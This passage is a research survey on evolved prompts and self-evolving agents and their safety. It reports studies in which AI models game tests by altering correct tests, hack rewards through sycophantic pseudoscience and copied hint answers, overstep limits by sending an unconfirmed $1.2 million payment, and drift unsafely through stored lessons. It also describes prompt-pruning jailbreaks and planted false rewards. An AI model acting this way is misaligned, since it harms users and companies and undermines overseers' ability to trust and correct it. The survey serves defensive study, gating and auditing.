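People can also remove a hack that they can read. Biddulph and Carroll had a model delete from the evolved prompt only the instructions that describe reward hacking, a step they call sanitization. They measured the flawed reward that GEPA had optimized and the true reward, which reflects what they wanted. After sanitization, the flawed reward generally fell, the true reward rose and the model hacked less often. The evolved prompts therefore contained useful advice that survived the deletion.

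Sanitizing a shortened version of the sycophancy prompt left only a few guidelines. The model should say that there is no scientific evidence for the suspicion, mention stress and fatigue, and suggest professional help. Before sanitization, this response was meant for skeptics, but without the sorting rule it applied to everyone.

Reading evolved prompts can also help developers improve a reward before they use it to train a model's weights. If a prompt includes an instruction to follow hints, they can remove the hints from the training questions. The word chain prompts show that the grader should not see the model's commentary. Prompts can also reveal harmless incentives. Many of the sycophancy prompts included instructions to refer skeptical users to mental health professionals, which Biddulph and Carroll traced to a line in the reward that favored suggestions to talk to a human.

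In two of the three environments, no evolved prompt earned as much reward as training the weights did. Weight training may therefore find strategies that prompt evolution misses, some of which may be hard to put into words. The gap narrowed when GEPA was given examples of a trained model's work, even without the model's reasoning. Researchers can also use such examples to study an already trained model, by evolving a prompt that reproduces part of what it does.

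A second limit is that an evolved prompt can omit what the model already does. An early version of the word chain task instructed the model to assess its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote no criticism. Because the model was already hacking before the search began, the optimizer did not need to add an instruction for it. Biddulph and Carroll had to change the task to require as many objections as possible to each phrase, so that a prompt would have to teach the hack.

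Some sanitized prompts still caused hacking, although less than before. In hinted MMLU, a hint could be a fake program that appeared to grade the model against a certain answer. A prompt that called the model a "logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy that answer more often. In targeted sycophancy, a style rule asking for jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Neither sentence tells the model to deceive anyone, and the sanitizing model did not remove either one. Worked examples can also cause hacking, since a model may imitate a hack in an example without being told to. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could spot such remnants. This is plausible for a jargon rule in a short prompt, but they did not test it.

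### Prompts that work but cannot be read

All this assumes that the evolved text is made of sentences. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) shows that a loop can do well without them. Its system, PromptQuine, starts from an ordinary prompt, usually one with a few worked examples, and searches for words to delete, without adding or reordering anything.

PromptQuine represents a prompt of $n$ tokens as a string of $n$ ones. To make a child, it copies a parent and turns between one and four of the ones into zeros, which deletes those tokens. There are $2^n$ ways to prune a prompt, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 tokens, which is too many to test. PromptQuine scores each child on a small set of labeled examples, picks parents by drawing a few candidates and taking the best, and considers only the new children for places in the population. Since old prompts do not stay in the population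 indefinitely, it fills up more slowly with copies of one early success. Finally, PromptQuine scores the best prompts again on a larger validation set.

The table shows the average accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on six classification tasks.

| Prompt | No pruning or evolution | Promptbreeder | PromptQuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worked example | 69.6% | 75.8% | 77.5% |
| Four worked examples | 72.0% | 75.2% | 81.3% |

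With one example, PromptQuine deleted about half of the prompt. On MultiArith, an InstructGPT model scored 81.5% with a version of APE's step-by-step phrase. A simpler pruning method cut the phrase to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", and the score rose to 86.7%. The harness compared the answers with correct ones, so these gains are not reward hacking. But nobody reading the two phrases could tell which would do better, or why deleting "this", "to be" and "have the" should help with arithmetic.

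The pruned prompts still make some sense. Many kept the labels the model has to choose between, such as "great" for a good review. When Wang and colleagues removed these labels, accuracy fell slightly on average, and it fell much further when they removed the whole answer part of the examples. But small features with no evident meaning also mattered. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, final accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 75.1% across three starting templates that differed only in things like separators, spacing and minor wording.

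Unreadable prompts can also make a model behave in ways a reviewer would want to stop. Wang and colleagues used PromptQuine to attack models' safety training. Pruning a prompt that contained two examples raised the share of harmful requests Vicuna-7B answered from about 50% to over 99%, as measured by simple text matching. A reviewer looking for suspicious instructions would have had less text to judge by in the pruned version.

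*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) had already reported that strings which mean nothing to a person can often replace ordinary prompts and lead to similar behavior. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) removed tokens from machine-made prompts for as long as the model still wrote the same continuation, and found that the last token was especially important. Such experiments can show which parts of a strange prompt affect the output, but reading the prompt is not enough to identify them.

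GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them and models normally write sentences. The score does not reward readability. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely unreadable prompt from GEPA, and they expect none from such methods unless someone trains the optimizer to write them. But an instruction can be enough to make a model try to write one. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) tells a model to write system prompts for a science test, with gibberish making up 65% to 90% of each prompt's tokens. p1 already trains its prompt writer on the score alone, although its best prompt was still in plain English.

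### When the text is evidence

A prompt can be readable and still have effects that no reader would foresee, as when GEPA's trivia about honey and dolphins sharply lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy. In *Optimizing the Score*, Wahi separates limits on the text, such as a maximum number of edits, from limits on behavior. The length of an addition doesn't reliably indicate how much it will change a model's behavior.

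Deleting text and measuring again shows how much a reading has explained. Let $h(p_0)$ be how often the model hacks with the starting prompt, $h(p)$ the rate with the evolved prompt, and $h(p_s)$ the rate after someone has removed every instruction that describes the hack. Then

$$h(p) = h(p_0) + \big[h(p_s) - h(p_0)\big] + \big[h(p) - h(p_s)\big].$$

Suppose the three rates are 10%, 70% and 25%. The model hacked 10% of the time before the search, which a reader could not learn from the evolved prompt. Another 15 points come from remnants that the reader took for harmless. The remaining 45 points come from instructions that the reader recognized, and the text was a good guide to behavior only for those.

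It is therefore easier to detect reward hacking by reading a prompt than to rule it out. An instruction to validate the beliefs of trusting users is strong evidence that the loop found a flaw in its reward, and that the model will exploit it if it follows instructions well. The lack of such an instruction is much weaker evidence of safety, because the model may already exploit the flaw without being told to, or an example, a style rule or a stray word may trigger the hack. This evidence is weakest when nobody can explain why the prompt works. One check is to rewrite the prompt in plain words with the same meaning and score it again. If the gain survives, the stated advice probably explains it. If the gain disappears, it depended on the exact wording, and understanding every sentence was not enough to explain why the prompt worked.

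Measuring $h$ requires a way to recognize hacking that does not share the scorer's flaw, such as having people read a sample of the outputs. Auditors often lack one because they do not know what the flaw is, and that is when reading the prompt helps most. An auditor who read the sorting rule in the sycophancy prompt would know to compare the answers given to trusting and skeptical users, but would have no reason to do so from the score alone.

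## Safety loss, corrupted feedback and re-testing

Companies usually test an agent's safety before they release it. If the agent then adds lessons to its playbook, or an optimizer keeps rewriting its prompt, the agent soon runs on instructions that nobody tested or approved. The weights are still the ones that passed, but the text is new. Let $u(p)$ be the share of harmful requests that the agent carries out with text $p$. The release test measures $u(p_0)$, and after $t$ edits the share is

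$$u(p_t) = u(p_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{t}\big[u(p_k) - u(p_{k-1})\big].$$

An edit that adds half a percentage point changes about one result in a test of 200 requests, which nobody would notice, but twenty such edits add ten points.

### Safety loss through memory and workflow

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines misevolution as self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. The paper tests for it in agents that retrain their weights, store memories, write tools or rearrange their own workflow. Memory and workflow are the closest of these to prompt evolution.

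For the memory test, Shao and colleagues used SE-Agent, a coding agent that extracts strategies from its past attempts, with the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent first spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of ordinary software repairs. The researchers then placed its strategies in the context and gave it 160 requests for malicious code. The agent had refused 159 of these requests without the strategies, but refused only 87 with them. It wrote harmful code for 33, and the other 40 responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

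The workflow test used AFlow, which searches for a good arrangement of model calls and writes it as code, so more than the prompt text evolved. After 20 rounds on short programming tasks, the best workflow generated three separate answers with the model and then used it to combine them into one. This last step sometimes selected a more detailed answer that was also more dangerous.

Another possible reason is that the last step passes over refusals when it has an alternative. The model refused 36.3% of the harmful requests when it answered once. If three answers were independent and the last step always passed over a refusal when it could, only $0.363^3$, or 4.8%, of requests would end in refusal, which is close to the measured 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, since three answers to one request tend to be alike.

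| | Before | After evolution | After, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory agent was reminded to treat its memories as references and decide independently. In the workflow, the model was reminded to consider safety when combining the answers. Both reminders improved safety, but neither restored it to its original level.

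An agent can also do harm by applying a useful lesson outside the situation where it learned it. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten questions after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to high ratings, which was true of that customer, but giving everyone refunds costs the company money. The agent had learned from its own record what earns a good score, which is a case of reward hacking without an optimizer.

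In 40 further cases, Shao and colleagues wrote the past experiences themselves and built a misleading pattern into them. With these memories, top models chose actions that had scored well before but hurt the user or the company in more than 60% of cases, compared with none when they had no memories. This figure measures how readily models follow such a pattern, not how often one arises.

### Repetitions and exceptions in 2026

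The SE-Agent result did not show whether the strategies themselves or simply a longer prompt weakened the refusals. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that learned only from harmless tasks, using ReasoningBank to store lessons and retrieve up to three at a time. In a control condition, extra system instructions of the same length replaced the lessons. The table shows the share of harmful web-browsing tasks that the agents carried out.

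| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the lessons therefore caused most of the rise. With a different memory system, AWM, successful attacks increased by 1.8 to 14 points for all seven models on all three benchmarks.

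Zhao, Zhang and colleagues then read the cases in which lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the responsible lessons described how to complete a task and contained nothing about when to stop. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, however, the lesson had mainly corrected an output format that had kept the agent from finishing the task. That part of the rise came from the agent getting better at tasks in general, including harmful ones, rather than from a loss of caution.

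Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, examined how a harmless lesson becomes too broad. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which an experience $H$ justifies a certain action, and $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ the situations that the agent's note $m$ covers. The note is too broad if it covers situations that the experience does not justify:

$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset.$$

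Even when a note is properly limited, the agent can apply it too widely when reading it. In one experiment, users told agents not to ask for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting old benchmark results. A typical note recorded that the user does not want to confirm actions. In a new session, the agent with this note sent a simulated \$1.2 million payment run to an unverified account, but without the note it stopped to ask. Over 300 high-stakes scenarios, such notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from under 1% to 66–81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the type of scenario, and to 35–58% for Claude Opus 4.7.

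The raw transcripts of the same chores usually had a smaller effect than the notes. In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests, where changing the test was the right fix. They later encountered correct tests that had detected a real defect. In 82.3% of cases with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the correct test so that it no longer detected the defect, compared with 0.8% with transcripts and 3.2% with no memory. Condensing an experience into a rule, as a playbook is meant to do, can thus remove the details that show when the rule applies. Liang and colleagues designed these scenarios to expose the failure, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

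Some results show little or no loss of safety. Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in that study, cheated on 18% of a set of impossible programming tasks without such notes and 19% with them, while Opus 4.8's rate rose from 29% to 74%. *Masked Erosion* (2026) describes three runs of GEPA that scored prompts only on task success. An automatic judge flagged 13 rewrites for removing a rule about when to use stored passwords. The researchers read all 13 and found that each had replaced the rule with a stricter one. GEPA kept three of these rewrites.

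Search can also improve safety if the score includes it. In *The Safety Operator* (2026), 31 of 65 optimized safety instructions reduced both successful attacks and needless refusals on held-out requests compared with the original instruction, though the largest reduction in needless refusals, 4.5 points, had a confidence interval that included zero. Safety loss is common but not inevitable. The strongest evidence of safety loss comes from agents that store lessons about completing tasks, with less evidence from optimizers that rewrite a single prompt.

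### Corrupted feedback

The experiments so far had no attacker, but an optimizer that learns from customers' messages, outside rating services or hired annotators may receive dishonest feedback. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested how such feedback affects a system prompt. The experiment ran TextGrad for 50 steps, with GPT-4.1 both answering the requests and rewriting the prompt. All the training requests were harmful, and the optimizer's instruction was always to make the model more helpful.

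| Feedback to the optimizer | Change in successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Honest helpfulness score | −2 points |
| Honest correctness score | +18 points |
| Harmfulness score in place of helpfulness | +48 points |
| False rewards planted in the requests | +23 points |
| The same, with the defense | +7 points |

Harmful requests alone did no damage when the score measured helpfulness, because safe answers also scored higher and the optimizer responded to that. When the score measured correctness, successful attacks rose by 18 points, even though nobody had tampered with the score. A company can therefore weaken its own system by choosing a score that leaves out safety.

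An attacker needs control over the scoring to swap in a harmfulness score, but any customer can plant false rewards by submitting requests. False rewards can do as much damage, since successful attacks also rose by 48 points when Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues combined them with the correctness score. The defense marks which text came from users so that the optimizer does not treat it as real feedback. With the helpfulness score, it reduced the rise in successful attacks from 23 points to 7 without making the answers less helpful. When only a tenth of the training data contained false rewards, the rise was 10 points.

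All these figures compare the starting prompt with the worst prompt found at any step. They measure the risk of stopping at the worst step, and the final prompt may be safer.

### Checks on changing instructions

#### Version history and human approval

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping an agent's skills under version control, which records the date and author of each change and lets a reviewer compare the old and new wording. It also recommends trying a new skill in an isolated environment, then moving it to a staging library and letting a person decide whether it goes into use. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) adds a form on which the agent proposing an edit lists the failure that prompted it, the cases it should fix and the cases it might harm, so that a reviewer can check the edit against its stated purpose.

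This is sensible engineering advice, but the evidence that reading edits prevents harm is mixed. A model rated 599 of the notes in Liang and colleagues' study and classed 93% as broader than what the user had said. But a note's breadth did not consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions, and some notes that seemed narrow still led to them. A reviewer who rejected every broad note would lose many harmless ones and miss some of the dangerous ones. Reading can also expose false alarms, as with the 13 in *Masked Erosion*, where people who looked at the wording could see at once that the automatic judge was wrong.

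#### Safety tests before acceptance

A gate can reject an edit that fails a test, as some optimizers already do for accuracy. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent can propose a rule, but ordinary software decides whether to keep it. The software replays recorded sessions and rejects any rule that makes a previously successful case worse, even if it improves others.

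Gates of this type prevent losses on whatever they measure. On a set of math problems, edits accepted by a simple gate made a DeepSeek-V4 agent fail 36.5% of the problems it could already solve, and the statistical gate in *SAGE* (2026) reduced this to zero. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), accepting every revision made a robot agent worse within a few rounds, whereas keeping only revisions that beat the current version raised its success on new tasks from 51% to 67%.

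These gates measured task success, which does not guarantee caution. Mitra and Saluja ran a strict gate on 12 customer-service lessons, with limits on how often a lesson could cause a wrong change to an order. The gate admitted two lessons and rejected four lessons for the agent to ask or confirm again, because each of the four hurt performance in at least one context. The rejections may have been right for those tasks, but the same lessons might be worth a small loss of accuracy in an agent that sometimes handles large payments.

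A safety gate therefore needs its own test cases, with harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts mostly change how readily a model refuses, and have less effect on how well it distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones, so an edit can look safer only because the agent refuses more of everything. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues saw this when they added records of refusals to an agent's memory. Successful attacks rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks.

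The clearest evidence for a safety gate comes from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, agents learned skills from tasks, half of them malicious by design, and then received harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. The paper's method, SafeEvolve, uses a model to check each new skill for dangerous steps and ranks skills by usefulness and risk when a later task needs one. SafeEvolve cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. Agents completed harmless tasks about as often as before during learning, but were somewhat less useful in the new session. A second version tested each repaired skill on harmless tasks, which preserved more usefulness, and reduced harm by 16 percentage points.

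A model that acts as the gate also needs testing. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) proposes running it on the same input with and without the property it should judge. If the scores are the same, the property is not affecting the gate's judgment. The test took 40 model calls. It needs repeating whenever the model, the prompt or the request format changes, because a gate that works in one setup can fail in another. In the same project, a company gateway had silently dropped a setting that the gate relied on.

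Asking the agent to check itself is a poor substitute. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested this by asking "Are you sure?" after agents gave answers that drew on stored memories. Performance fell by 10% to 28% on average, depending on the memory system, because the question made agents rely even more on misleading or outdated memories.

#### Limits on what may change

A developer can let the optimizer edit some parts of the text and lock the rest. Another method called *SafeEvolve* (2026) lets the optimizer rewrite only the safety prompt and tells it to leave the tools, the task data and the scoring alone. This limit is an instruction, so it works only if the model follows it. Software that accepts changes to only one file would enforce the limit. Mao and colleagues instead limit the type of edit. The model that repairs a risky skill may delete text or narrow a rule, but it cannot add anything.

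Locking the safety instructions does not protect an agent whose memory keeps growing. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, agents became less safe even though the lessons were in a separate part of the prompt. The lessons also need limits, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends storing each one with its conditions, the user and task it came from, and an expiry date. The refund lesson would then be about one customer's complaint rather than customers in general.

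#### Rollback

If the weights are frozen, restoring the old text restores the old agent, provided the model, tools and memory format are also unchanged. *MemEvoBench* (2026) supports this, since removing the evolved memory substantially reduced successful attacks. But a bad lesson may already have shaped later ones, so deleting only that lesson may not be enough. Developers need a record of which lessons came from which. Mao and colleagues also quarantine suspicious skills, which takes them out of use but lets developers restore them.

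Rollback does not undo what the agent has already done. Removing the refund lesson does not recover the refunds, and restoring a robot's instructions does not repair an object it has crushed.

### A gain in accuracy that fails the safety test

In this made-up example, an optimizer proposes a new rule for a customer-service agent: "If a customer asks twice for a refund, grant it." The company has decided in advance to accept an edit only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy lies above zero and the interval for the change in unsafe actions stays below two percentage points.

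The harness runs the old and new prompts on 400 ordinary tasks and on 200 requests that the agent should refuse or pass to a person.

| | Old prompt | New prompt | Turned right | Turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks done correctly | 288 of 400 | 304 of 400 | 30 | 14 |
| Unsafe actions | 4 of 200 | 15 of 200 | 1 | 12 |

If $b$ results turn one way and $c$ the other among $n$ cases, the change is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

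$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Accuracy rises by 4 points (interval 0.8 to 7.2), so the edit meets the first condition. But unsafe actions also rise by 5.5 points (interval 2.0 to 9.0), so the gate rejects the edit. A harness that measured only accuracy would have kept it.

The optimizer then narrows the rule to customers whose order is recorded as lost. With this version, 24 ordinary tasks go from wrong to right and 12 go from right to wrong, a gain of 3 points with an interval from 0.1 to 5.9. No result on the safety requests changes, so the formula would give a standard error of zero and can't be used here. By a common rule of thumb, an event that never occurs in $n$ trials probably has a true rate below $3/n$, which is 1.5% for 200 requests. The edit passes, but the company should still confirm it on new requests because the optimizer has now had two tries at the same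 ones.

This test is too small to rule out rare but serious harm. To show that an edit causes new unsafe actions in fewer than one in a thousand requests, the harness would have to run about 3,000 safety requests without a failure.

### When edits come by the hundred

If an agent proposes 300 edits a week, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each would need 25 hours to read them, not counting time to investigate the doubtful ones. Testing every edit on 600 cases, as in the example, takes 180,000 runs. Mitra and Saluja's gate used 20,400 decisions on 12 lessons, or 1,700 per lesson. At that rate, 300 lessons would take 510,000 decisions.

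Developers can avoid much of this by testing in stages. GEPA drops many edits after trying them on three problems, and only edits that pass the quick accuracy test need the safety test. If an optimizer works offline and people use only its final prompt, a person can review that prompt alone. For a playbook that changes with every task, the company can release new lessons in weekly batches. The agent then learns more slowly, but people always know which text is in use.

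When a batch of edits fails, the result doesn't show which edit caused the failure. If a single edit out of 128 is responsible, the harness can find it in seven tests by repeatedly splitting the edits in half and keeping the half that fails. This doesn't work if the harm comes from two edits that are safe separately.

If 30 of the 300 weekly edits are harmful, a gate that catches 90% of them still lets three into use. A gate that compares each version only with the one before can also approve a long series of small losses in safety. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* therefore recommends repeating the safety tests later and comparing the agent with its recorded baseline. In the example, the company would keep the results from the release test and require every later version to stay within two points of them.

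For most systems, reviewers should probably focus on the few edits that change permissions, payments or rules about asking a person. Liang and colleagues similarly suggest that agents, while they work, ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action, but they have not tested this rule.

### What rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for changes made after release to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A change requires a new assessment if it is a substantial modification, meaning that the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. A company that substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The Act does not mention evolved prompts, but its definition refers to the whole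 system and not just the model, so a rewritten prompt could count as a substantial modification.

For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act does not count changes as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them. Providers of these systems must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs affect later inputs. The Act leaves unclear whether an agent with frozen weights and a growing playbook "continues to learn", though its behavior does change through use. If such an agent qualifies, its provider might document which parts can change and which tests every edit must pass, but this might not cover a lesson whose content nobody could have predicted.

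These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since July 27, 2026 moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to test a model with the software, tools and prompting techniques that bring out its abilities, and under conditions similar to its expected use. They also agree to update their risk report if the model's abilities or its use in other systems change materially. An evolved prompt could cause such a change, but the code does not list evolved prompts as a reason to retest. The code applies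 to the model's developer, who may never see the prompts a customer's agent writes.

Developers' own frameworks leave similar room for judgment. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for new testing when a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model means the earlier reports no longer apply. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities, which could include better prompts. Anthropic has since reorganized the policy around risk reports and safety roadmaps. Neither company's criteria for re-testing mention prompts that evolve after release. Both frameworks also concern severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so they would not require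 re-testing a customer-service agent that had learned to grant every refund.
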